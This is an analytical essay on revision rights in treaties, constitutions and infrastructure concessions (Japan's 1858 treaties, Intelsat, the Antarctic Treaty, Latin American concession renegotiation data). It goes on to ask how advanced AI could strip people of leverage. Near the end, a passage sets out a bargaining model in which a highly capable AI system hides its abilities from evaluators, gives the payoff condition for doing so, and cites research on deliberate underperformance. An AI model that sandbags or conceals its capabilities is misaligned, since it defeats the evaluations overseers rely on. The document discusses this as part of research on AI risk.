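In 1858 Japan signed commercial treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. The treaties placed foreigners in Japan under the jurisdiction of their own consuls and left Japan unable to set its own tariffs. The American treaty allowed either government to ask for revision after 4 July 1872 if it gave a year's notice. Commissioners from both sides would then decide on the amendments that experience had shown to be desirable. If they didn't agree, the old terms would continue.

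Japan began early, sending a mission under Iwakura Tomomi to the United States and Europe in December 1871. The mission tried to open negotiations in Washington, but its members turned out to lack the authority to sign a treaty, so two of them went back to Japan to get it. The talks still failed. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own tariffs, but only if the other powers did the same, which they did not.

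The other powers could refuse partly because their treaties had most-favoured-nation clauses, which let each power claim any privilege that Japan gave another. Japan therefore gained little from persuading one power at a time. It negotiated with all of them together in 1886 and 1887, but the draft would have put foreign judges in Japanese courts, and opposition at home forced the government to abandon it. Another attempt ended in 1889 after the foreign minister lost a leg in a bombing.

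Britain finally agreed to revision in a treaty signed on 16 July 1894. It gave up consular jurisdiction from 1899, and Japan opened its interior to British merchants. The other powers made similar treaties over the next few years. Japan gained full control of its tariffs only in 1911, almost forty years after it could first ask for revision.

Japan had introduced a criminal code on European lines in the 1880s and a constitution in 1889, which removed the main reason Western governments gave for keeping their own courts there. It could also offer foreigners access to its interior. In 1893 opposition politicians demanded that the government enforce the old treaties to the letter, which would have confined foreign merchants more strictly to the treaty ports. The government resisted, but the demand showed the British that the old terms could become less convenient for them. Britain was also worried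 about Russian expansion, which gave it a reason to want a friendly Japan.

Japan had built a modern army and navy by 1894, but fighting with China began nine days after Britain signed the new treaty. Japan's victory in 1895 therefore can't explain why Britain signed, though it may have led the other powers to revise their treaties sooner. Japan's right to ask for revision was no stronger in 1894 than in 1872. Japan became able to use that right by changing its courts, its armed forces and its value to Britain, none of which the earlier treaty required.

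### Intelsat

Intelsat built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. Its members were governments and their telecommunications bodies, and Comsat, a private company that the United States created by law in 1962, managed it. The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964 that provided for its own renegotiation.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required a committee of the members to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The US government then had to convene an international conference within three months. Whatever form the new arrangements took, they had to let every party contribute to general policy. The parties were to aim for entry into force by January 1970, and the interim terms would continue until then.

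All the members held this right, but the Europeans, who had no communications satellites or rockets to launch them, had pressed for it hardest. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system" and that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting Comsat manage the interim system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes the outcome as a trade in which the United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms and accepted that it would probably do worse later.

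The Europeans had also organised themselves before the bargaining began. Comsat wanted to negotiate with them one country at a time, but in March 1964 they replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Chayes wrote in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Comsat might now realise that bilateral talks were not possible. Nine days after the Europeans' letter, Chayes told them that an American delegation was coming.

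The interim terms still heavily favored the United States. Each member voted in proportion to its quota, or share of the investment. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1 percent at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The minimum follows from a rule that capped newcomers' combined quota at 17 percent and reduced everyone else's in proportion. But the two figures don't quite match, because 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, just short of a majority. A minimum of 50.5 requires a starting share of nearly 61 percent, which is probably the right figure.

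The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could carry routine decisions alone. The most important decisions, such as budgets and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held. No coalition could reach that total without the United States, so it had a veto, but it also needed some support. The other members could block such a decision only by combining about 27 of their roughly 40 points.

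The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. By then the Europeans were less united than they had been in 1964. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle, Miller and colleagues, 1968), a set of internal American papers, reported that the Europeans had no common answer to the American proposals. France opposed a single global system, and most of the others disagreed but did not want to say so openly. Still, the European states had agreed on one demand, that no single country, and no combination of the two or three largest investors, should be able to impose or block a decision through weighted votes.

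The negotiations took twenty-seven months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 and later also chaired the conference, recalled that the breakthrough was a compromise package from Japan and Australia in 1970 (Seavey, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The delegates settled the remaining issues in May 1971, and the definitive agreement took effect in February 1973.

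The agreement, printed in the United Nations treaty series, capped any member's votes on the new Board of Governors at 40 percent and divided the excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever votes they held. The first route still required the United States' support if it held 40 percent, but the second meant that it could no longer block a decision alone. It could do so only with any three other governors.

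Comsat lost the management of the system more slowly. It became a contractor, under a contract that ran until the end of the sixth year, early in 1979. A new Secretary General could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise Comsat. A Director General, who would supervise Comsat, had to take office by the end of 1976. Even after Comsat's contract ended, the Director General had to hire outside firms for technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still hope to win some of that work.

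Under this part of the agreement, Comsat's contract ended on a fixed date, and the governments had to choose a permanent management structure within five years. Unlike the interim agreement, it had no clause keeping Comsat in charge until they settled any dispute over the structure.

### Why the United States gave way

The United States had the satellites, the rockets and a majority of the votes, and the interim terms would have continued if the talks had failed. Based on the reasoning in the previous section, we would expect the United States to have conceded very little.

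The fixed deadline is part of the explanation. The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the conference opened within the three months allowed. The 1964 agreement specified who had to write the report, who had to call the conference and by when, whereas the UN's 1955 decision left the date to a committee. But the deadline didn't guarantee that the work would be finished on time. The 1968 report left many of the hard questions open, and the new terms came three years after the target date. Comsat's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) noted that the interim agreements did not define when the new arrangements would count as in force. The United States kept its majority throughout the delay, and Comsat stayed in its post.

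Intelsat's growing membership mattered mainly because the forum changed from the interim committee to a conference. Washburn told Seavey that Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. On the committee, the limit on newcomers' votes protected the American majority no matter how many states joined. At the conference, the draft American rules gave each government one vote and required two thirds to adopt a text. Doyle and colleagues had warned that the other members would resent weighted voting and present it publicly as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. The other members could isolate the United States, but no vote could bind it to an agreement it refused to sign.

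They could also withhold cooperation. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that foreign governments had to build ground stations or allow others to build them, and that an international body with one vote per nation allocated the radio frequencies. A satellite call from New York to Lagos, for example, needs a ground station near Lagos. This leverage is strong before a network exists, and it helps to explain why the United States sought partners.

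By 1969 the threat of members leaving was probably weaker, because many had already built stations and used the service. A member could withdraw on three months' notice but would still owe a share of the costs of existing contracts. Doyle and colleagues concluded that a permanent American veto was unobtainable, citing the strength of the objections from the Europeans and others. They did not mention the threat of withdrawal.

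A rival system was a more plausible threat. Europe was considering whether to develop its own rockets, while Washington wanted European money for the space programme that would follow Apollo. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told Comsat's president in January 1971 that the Europeans would not join that programme unless the United States promised to launch regional satellites that Intelsat's members had approved. He proposed to promise launches only for satellites that two thirds of Intelsat's assembly supported, and he thought such support very unlikely if the United States objected. The Europeans could therefore withhold their money, but they still depended on American rockets. The final agreement required states that wanted a regional system to consult Intelsat first, though according to Washburn, Intelsat's findings were only recommendations.

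Cold War politics gave the United States a reason to care about objections that it could have ignored. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States chose an international system largely to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in poorer countries, and committed itself before other states had put any substantial pressure on it. A system that looked American-controlled would have served that aim badly. Doyle and colleagues wanted the conference to give the impression that Intelsat was not "an exclusive club, dominated by the U.S." They also suggested an assembly with prestige but without the basic power to decide, to give small states a greater sense of participation.

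The United States also gave up less of value than the voting figures suggest. Doyle and colleagues proposed trading the veto for something like a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years, which is close to what happened. They thought a ban on vetoes by any two members would do little harm, since the United States could almost certainly find two or more others that would not want to overrule it on an important matter. The final rule required three. Washburn added that Comsat expected its share of traffic to fall as other countries used the system more, so it would have lost some of the votes the cap took away anyway.

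Washburn had a stake in this account because he was defending an agreement he had negotiated. He was also speaking fourteen years later, to an interviewer for Comsat's own history project. But he recalled that Comsat's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat, which suggests that the company gave up something it valued.

The deadline explains the timing of the talks better than their result. The result probably owed more to the American wish for a single system that other countries joined willingly. That wish gave the other members leverage even when they could not credibly threaten to leave, and American negotiators expected their position to weaken with time.

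This last condition limits what we can learn about AI from Intelsat. MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. They note that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan and the Netherlands. They also concede that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence for an early agreement if its dominance is growing. The region's operator is also growing more dominant, so it has good reason to promise a review and risks little by doing so.

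### The Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty, in force since June 1961, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and freezes the territorial claims of seven states. Under Article XII, any consultative party could ask for a conference to review how the treaty was working once it had been in force for thirty years. The consultative parties are the twelve original signatories and states that have since shown a substantial research interest. If a conference approved an amendment that then failed to enter into force within two years, any party could give notice to leave.

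Any consultative party has been able to call a review conference since June 1991, but none has. The parties could probably manage one, since they meet regularly and have scientists on the continent. They have also shown that they can abandon one major agreement and negotiate another within about two years. They spent most of the 1980s on an agreement to regulate mining, which collapsed after Australia and France refused to join it in 1989, and in October 1991 they signed a protocol that banned mining.

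The parties to the Antarctic Treaty can fairly be called content with it, although they may also fear the alternative. A general review could reopen the question of who owns Antarctica, and a failed amendment could start a series of withdrawals. A claimant that dislikes some of the terms may still prefer them to a contest over territory, in which case its right to call for a review is real even if it chooses not to use it.

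States outside the group were less content. From 1983 Malaysia campaigned at the United Nations against what it regarded as a privileged club running Antarctica. Malaysia had no right to call a review, so the fact that the consultative parties never called one is not evidence of what Malaysia thought. It joined the treaty in 2011 but did not become a consultative party.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Revision right | Holders' leverage | Result |
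|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 19 | Ask the Assembly to advise reconsideration | Bolivia had little; China had some, outside the League | No advice ever given |
| UN Charter, Article 109(3) | Vote on calling a review conference in 1955 | Votes, but each permanent member could refuse any change | Conference approved in principle, never held |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Decide the length of the extension in 1995 | Real, but a short extension would also hurt the holders | Indefinite extension in return for promises only partly kept |
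| Japan's treaties of 1858 | Ask for revision from 1872 | Weak at first, stronger after reform | First major revision signed in 1894, tariff control in 1911 |
| Intelsat | Report by 1969, then a conference | Consent, legitimacy and possible rival systems | American votes capped at 40 percent; Comsat lost management by 1979 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Any consultative party may call a review from 1991 | High | Never used, apparently by choice |

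Japan and Intelsat's members obtained changes even though the old terms would have continued by default, so that default can't by itself explain why some of these rights failed. In both cases the stronger side wanted something the old terms did not give it. Britain wanted access to Japan's interior and a friend in the region, and the United States wanted a satellite system that other countries would regard as their own.

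However, six cases can support almost any explanation, especially when the person choosing them already knows how they ended. Article 19 is famous because it failed, and people looking for a model study Intelsat because it succeeded. Such lists rarely include treaties whose parties made small, useful changes at a routine review. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered. Intelsat had a deadline, a shared commercial service, a Cold War sponsor and a leader that expected its own decline, and there is no otherwise similar case that lacked one of these.

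More histories of this kind would still not separate the effect of a clause's wording from that of the parties' leverage, because weak parties tend to get weak clauses. The states that wanted a stronger Article 19 lacked the leverage to get one in 1919, and some of them still lacked it when they came to use the article. Even with better wording, they might have failed. Separating the two effects would require many agreements between similar parties, chosen before anyone knew which agreements had changed.

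## Counts of constitutional amendments and renegotiated contracts

Researchers have compared large numbers of constitutions, public contracts and treaties. Their counts help show whether agreements with easier revision rules change more often, and which side usually gets the changes it wants. Theorists disagree about what to expect. Some think powerful parties can work around written rules, while others try to explain why such parties often obey them.

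### Legal power and actual power

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) distinguishes de jure power, which institutions confer, from de facto power, which comes from such things as wealth, organisation and weapons. In their model, a reform that gives citizens more de jure power also gives the elite a reason to invest in de facto power, and this investment can partly or fully offset the reform. The result can be a "captured democracy", which survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite. In the American South after the Civil War, for example, Black men gained the vote, but white elites used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to keep political control and cheap labour.

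A revision right gives a party de jure power, but much of a party's leverage is de facto. If a region wins a stronger review clause in its contract with an operator, the operator has more reason to try to win over councillors or hire away the region's engineers before the review. The contract's terms might then stay the same, and a comparison of many such contracts would show no effect from stronger clauses.

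In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why the powerful ever obey written rules. A popular president could presumably ignore the constitution during a war that most voters support. Court enforcement doesn't fully answer the question, because it doesn't explain why presidents and majorities listen to judges. Levinson starts from Madison, who hoped to protect constitutional values by giving decisions to people with an interest in upholding them. This works only if their interests stay aligned with those values and nobody can easily take the decisions away from them.

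Madison never explained why the second condition would hold. Levinson argues that decision-making structures may become entrenched more easily than particular outcomes do. One plausible reason is that a party that loses a vote this year may need the same procedure next year, while a party that dislikes a fixed price has no such reason to defend it. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz replies that Levinson leaves out morality, since some people feel obliged to accept the community's judgment of the public good. That feeling probably restrains an operator's shareholders less than it restrains a president.

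In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation based on coordination. A ruler can mistreat one group as long as enough of the others keep supporting him. The groups could stop him by acting together, but each needs to know that the others will join in, and they may disagree about what counts as mistreatment. A written limit gives them a shared signal for when to act.

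Suppose the operator serves two towns and withholds the yearly accounts from one of them, which loses 3 as a result. If both towns suspend their payments, each loses 1 and the operator gives in. The unharmed town will join only if it expects the same help when it is harmed. If the contract requires the accounts by 31 March, both towns know on 1 April that the operator has broken it. If the contract only promises "appropriate information", they may spend the spring arguing about whether the operator has broken it. By this reasoning, wording matters a good deal, but only while the towns can still hurt the operator by acting together.

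### Amendment rules and amendment rates

The political scientist John Burgess called the amending clause the most important part of a constitution. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* describes this view as seemingly self-evident. If Burgess was right, countries with demanding amendment rules should amend their constitutions less often than countries with easy ones.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) used data on national constitutions to test whether how often countries amend them is related to the size of the majority required, the number of bodies that must approve a change, whether the legislature must vote in more than one session, and several other features. They also included what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they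 used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

Amendment culture predicted change better than the amendment rule did. Most features of the rule had no statistically significant effect, and constitutions that required larger majorities were amended somewhat more often. Only the number of approving bodies had the expected effect. Constitutions that required approval from more bodies had fewer amendments.

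The measure of culture is open to doubt because countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so a low amendment rate under the old constitution may be due to the rule. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that US amendment culture looks "fossilized" on this measure because the country never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But Americans had wanted to amend the Articles and were stopped by the requirement that every state agree. In 1782, Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat a proposal to let Congress tax imports.

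Amendment rules can affect how often constitutions are amended even if the statistical link is weak. Suppose that written difficulty and unwritten custom are unrelated, and that a unit of either slows amendment equally. If custom varies two and a half times as much between countries as written difficulty does, the written rules explain only about 14 percent of the variation in amendment rates (1/(1 + 2.5²) ≈ 0.14). Relaxing a rule would still lead to more amendments on average, but we could not accurately predict a country's amendment rate from its written rules alone.

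The legal scholar Richard Albert is more sceptical of such rankings. He describes constitutions that are amendable in law but not in practice, because political conditions prevent the required agreement. In Canada, one of his examples, many major amendments need the consent of Parliament and of seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the provinces' population. After two large reform packages failed in 1990 and 1992, Parliament passed a statute in 1996 that in effect gave five regions a veto over many amendments the government might propose. Some provinces also require a referendum first. A ranking based on the written amendment formula would not reflect these developments, because the formula stayed the same.

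Something similar can happen to texts that are much easier to amend. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) cites American statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act. Congress can amend them through ordinary legislation, without the states' approval, but lawyers have come to treat them as practically fixed. Judges then do much of the updating by reinterpreting the old words. A count of amendments misses these changes, which happen without the consent an amendment would need. In the region's case, the operator would probably be the party reinterpreting the contract from day to day.

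### Who reopens public contracts

Concessions are the nearest existing counterpart to the region's contract with its operator. In a concession, a government lets a private company run a public service, such as a water network or toll road, for a fixed period, after which the assets return to the government. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) assembled data on 942 concessions awarded in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries between the mid-1980s and 2000.

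By 2000 the parties had renegotiated 281 of the concessions, or 30 percent. The share rises to 42 percent without telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright. The concessions were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but the average renegotiation came 2.2 years after the award. The operator asked for it in 61 percent of cases, the government in 26 percent, and both jointly in the rest.

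Guasch also recorded which way the terms moved:

| Term | Share of renegotiations that favoured the operator | Share that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices charged to users | 62% | 19% |
| Timing of required investment | 69% | 18% |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |
| Asset base used to calculate returns | 46% | 22% |

Guasch counted only significant changes that the contract had not provided for and left out scheduled price reviews, so these figures do not measure how well revision rights work. In most of these cases, a party reopened terms that the contract had treated as settled. Many of the operators got changes without a right to reopen the terms, unlike a region that has a nominal right to do so but can't get the terms changed.

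Operators often gained leverage by threatening to abandon the service. Guasch thinks this explains much of the difference between sectors. The parties renegotiated 74 percent of water and sanitation concessions but only 10 percent of those in energy. A government could more easily turn to another supplier in energy than in water, because a city usually has only one water network. The World Bank describes a similar effect during construction, when a government under pressure to deliver a project loses bargaining power with every delay.

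Companies that expect to renegotiate may also bid too low on purpose. Outside telecommunications, governments renegotiated 46 percent of the contracts awarded by competitive bidding but only 8 percent of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch explains that directly chosen companies got generous terms at the start and had less reason to ask for more. But 143 of the 184 directly awarded contracts outside telecommunications were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of bidding.

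The party that bears the risk is often the one that requests renegotiation. Operators made 83 percent of the requests under price caps, where they absorb any unexpected rise in costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, which lets prices follow costs, they made 26 percent and governments made 34 percent. Guasch's figures are not entirely consistent. Governments made only 6 percent of requests under price caps, which covered more than half of all concessions, so it is hard to see how they could have made 26 percent overall. Still, the gap between the two regimes is large enough that we shouldn't read the operators' 61 percent share overall simply as a measure of their power.

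Users often gained little even when services became more efficient. In Argentina, water companies became about 6 percent more efficient each year, but the prices of the largest one, Aguas Argentinas, rose by 1.75 percent a year after inflation. Gas distributors became 2.9 percent more efficient each year but cut their prices by only 0.8 percent. Part of the difference went to the state through taxes. A government can therefore benefit from a contract that does little for its residents, and the government, not the residents, holds the right to renegotiate.

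### Whether the rules made a difference

Renegotiation was less common under some formal arrangements. The parties renegotiated 17 percent of the concessions that had a regulatory agency and 61 percent of those that had none. They renegotiated 17 percent of the concessions whose rules were in a law and 40 percent of those whose rules were only in the contract.

The histories of individual treaties did not show whether weak clauses cause bad results or weak parties get weak clauses. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, tried to separate these explanations for renegotiations that governments began. They studied 307 transport and water concessions in five countries, 162 of which had been renegotiated. They predicted each contract's terms from those common at the time in other countries, in both the same sector and different ones. A weak Colombian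 ministry can't affect the clauses in Chilean contracts, so the terms predicted for Colombian contracts should not reflect that ministry's weakness. The method would still give misleading results if an unmeasured cause, such as a regional debt crisis, shaped both the contracts and the later renegotiations.

They found that having a regulator in place when the government awarded the concession still made a difference, especially where governance was weak and politicians were likely to seize the company's returns. This finding supports formal arrangements more than the constitutional data do. But a regulator has staff and information as well as legal authority, so unlike a higher voting threshold, it also adds to practical capacity.

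The same study describes hold-up by governments after companies had already invested. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut road tolls shortly before an election without the operator's agreement. In Limeira, the mayor refused price increases that the contract made automatic.

### Later counts

Renegotiation seems to have become more common in Latin America. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts*, a draft by Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), reports that the parties had renegotiated 68 percent of public-private contracts, on average about a year after the award. It only repeats the 2004 figures on who requested renegotiation, so it doesn't show whether operators still made the most requests.

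The draft also reports data that Bitran, Nieto-Parra and Robledo collected on 65 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru from 1993 to 2010. Governments led more often than companies, in 84 percent of renegotiations in Chile, 64 percent in Peru and 40 percent in Colombia. Companies led in 12 to 23 percent, and the two sides led jointly in the rest.

The party that led a renegotiation didn't always gain from it. In Chile, governments often reopened contracts to add works missing from the original plans, and more than half of the changes passed some of the cost to later budgets. Colombia's 25 concessions were renegotiated more than 400 times, at an average public cost of $267 million per concession, slightly more than the average initial contract value. Guasch and colleagues note that renegotiation can let a government bypass the usual approval process, including a vote in parliament. A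 minister who asks for a change may get a new road before the next election and leave taxpayers to pay for it later.

The results are more balanced in a sample that reaches beyond Latin America. GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20 countries, studied 146 projects from several regions that had secured their financing between 2005 and 2015. The parties had renegotiated 48 of them (33 percent), including 25 in Latin America and 12 in Europe. Companies and governments had started equal numbers of these renegotiations. Prices rose in 13 cases and fell in 10, but six of the ten cuts were in Brazil, so the near-even balance between increases and cuts depends heavily on one country. The 33 percent figure also understates the rate over the whole life of a contract, because many projects were still young. Among those old enough to compare, about 45 percent had been renegotiated by their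 tenth year.

Portugal shows that a government can win a large revision even from a poor starting position. Risso cites average renegotiation rates of 67 percent in water and 100 percent in transport there. During its bailout, the government halted all planned public-private projects, set up a central unit for them and hired the accountants Ernst & Young to assess the renegotiations. In 2013 it opened talks on 16 road contracts and forecast savings of €6.6 billion, or 22 percent. The unit and the accountants helped it coordinate and gave it information, and the bailout made its refusal to keep paying the old amounts more believable. But the lenders also had to consent, and by September 2014 they had approved only five of the 16 new contracts.

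### Exit and duration clauses in treaties

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty series. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and include many routine agreements. Most allow a party to withdraw, and many last only for a fixed term.

Koremenos argues that states choose these clauses deliberately. When they don't know how an agreement will divide the gains, a fixed term lets them see how it works before they commit for longer. In earlier work she found that agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have limited terms. States would be unlikely to choose these clauses if they thought them worthless, but they make that choice at signing, when they may well misjudge how much leverage they will have later.

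Counts of actual withdrawals are scarcer. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or roughly 25 a year. There were thousands of such treaties, so states used the right to withdraw rarely, though regularly. The total doesn't show how many other states wanted to leave but couldn't accept the consequences, or how many got better terms by threatening to leave.

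### Rights that work without being used

A party can get what it wants from a revision right without using it. The North American Free Trade Agreement let any member leave on six months' notice. In 2017 President Trump threatened to withdraw, and the three members then negotiated a replacement, which took effect in 2020. The United States never gave notice, so a count of withdrawals would not include this case.

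Operators' threats to abandon a concession are similar. Guasch and colleagues report that only 85 of 1,713 public-private projects in Latin America, about 5 percent, were cancelled. If governments had regularly refused to renegotiate, we would expect more projects to have collapsed. The low figure suggests to them that governments usually gave way. If so, the threat worked partly because operators rarely had to carry it out.

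How often a right is used can therefore be a misleading measure of how effective it is. Suppose a hundred regions still have their own engineers and a hundred do not. The operators expect strong challenges from the first group and improve the terms for 90 of them in year nine, so only ten call a review. In the second group, 30 regions call a review because their residents are angry, and all 30 reviews fail. A researcher who counted reviews would conclude that the second group had the more effective right.

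Counting successful changes would correct this mistake only if the data included what the operators offered beforehand. Guasch's data do not, because he left out scheduled reviews. He also recorded only contracts that changed, so his data omit requests that the other side refused and requests that a government never made because it expected a refusal.

A better test would follow the terms from year to year. If operators in the first group raise the regions' shares in year nine but not in years five or six, the coming review is probably the reason. But a fall in costs or an election in year nine could produce the same rise, so researchers would also need to compare similar contracts with different review dates. They would have to look beyond formal amendments too, because an operator can lower its prices or hire more local staff without changing the contract.

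## How advanced AI could remove leverage, information and coordination

In all the agreements counted so far, the stronger side needed people. A water company in Buenos Aires needed customers who earned enough to pay their bills, and the government that granted its concession needed those customers' taxes and votes. A weak party could therefore hope to grow stronger, as Japan did between 1872 and 1894. That hope would be much less reasonable if AI systems did most of the work, because people would have less to withhold and might find it harder to see what was happening or respond in time.

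### Work, taxes and soldiers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work to function. They consider this need probably the more important influence. It is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Around 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent, so most companies make money by hiring people and selling things to them.

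This dependence could end without anyone seizing power. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that fears its neighbours has a similar reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues examine the consequences for three things a state needs from its citizens. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If machines do the policing and fighting, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order or turn against it because of how it treats their families. And if AI systems draft and apply the law, officials and judges have less discretion.

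Elections are also a revision right, since they let citizens replace a government whose terms they no longer accept. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens would then have the right to vote almost in name only.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the incentives of states and large companies, which invest in people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power. If AI brings in the revenue, a government gains little from building schools. Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue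 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest the curse will be taking hold when other governments' accounts start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. By their account, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's people evidently had some leverage that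 didn't come from their work.

Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of leverage would survive advanced AI, because a state with better surveillance and armed drones has less to fear from a revolt. They find more hope in Norway, which was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for efforts to build institutions early. But Norway is only a partial test, because the state still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, army and oil platforms.

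Leverage can also disappear before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. If teenagers in the region expect AI to run the water network, few will study to become water engineers. The region then becomes less able to run the network without the operator, even if the operator's systems turn out worse than expected.

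### Systems that only one side understands

A region that still had some leverage would need to know when to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely. A council can question a human official about a decision, but it may not be able to follow how an AI system reached one and may need another AI system to check. If the operator also supplies that system, the council gets all its information about the decision from the operator's own products.

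People have to notice that the terms have gone wrong before they can use a revision right, and good results could make this harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people remain rich, services improve and crime falls, while labour's share of GDP shrinks towards zero and people have less and less say in economic decisions. The region's water bills might fall every year, and nobody would have an obvious reason to ask how much more the operator was keeping.

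The stronger side may also hide what it can do. Mohseni's application of Nash's bargaining theory to people and AI systems includes a model in which people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. A highly capable system therefore gains by appearing weak, and it will do so if it loses less by hiding than the gain from continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 10 and evaluators catch 60 percent of attempts, the system hides whenever it loses less than 4 by doing so. As long as highly capable systems aren't too common, all of them hide, including those that mean well, so trying to hide isn't evidence of bad intentions.

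Researchers have got language models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. This shows that models can hide their abilities, but not that they would do so unprompted. Contracts can also encourage concealment. If a review opens once the operator's yearly savings pass 200, an operator that has saved more than that has a reason to report 190.

The weaker side could use AI to read contracts and audit accounts, which would make it more able to use its revision rights. How much this helps depends on whether it can get the records and use an AI system that the other side doesn't control.

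### Assemblies and courts that run late

Suppose the region notices the problem in year ten. The council spends a year consulting the towns, and the operator's lawyers keep the matter in court for two more. By then the operator may have replaced the systems the complaint was about.

Drago and Laine worry about the same delay on a national scale. They expect much worse damage if a society learns about full automation and goes through it within one election cycle, because political movements take time to build. Legislatures can act within weeks in an emergency, as many did when the pandemic began in 2020. But a slow loss of influence may never look like an emergency, and people may recognise it only after they have lost most of the means to make their demands effective.

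Even people who agree on a demand may struggle to act together. In Weingast's account, citizens can restrain a ruler only if each expects the others to join in. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state with advanced AI might predict a protest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. Such a state could also shape what citizens read and believe, making them less likely to agree on a demand.

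Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI takes most jobs, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues note that this would make citizens depend on the government for money, reversing the old relationship between a government and its taxpayers. A citizen who objects to the government's terms might then risk her only income, although she would be even worse off if the state paid nothing.

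### A threshold for losing leverage

Mohseni's model shows how much leverage people need. People and an AI population bargain over how to divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. AI independence (θ) is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without people's work. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing if people stop working. If bargaining fails, people may also be able to damage the AI's output, perhaps by cutting power to data centres. The model writes this damage as γ, a fraction of the AI's full output. The model requires only that the AI acts as if it has goals. If the AI is just a tool, the other party is whoever controls it.

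People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive those resources are for them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. The share they need to stay as well off as before AI is x_h = 1/s. If AI raises s to 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

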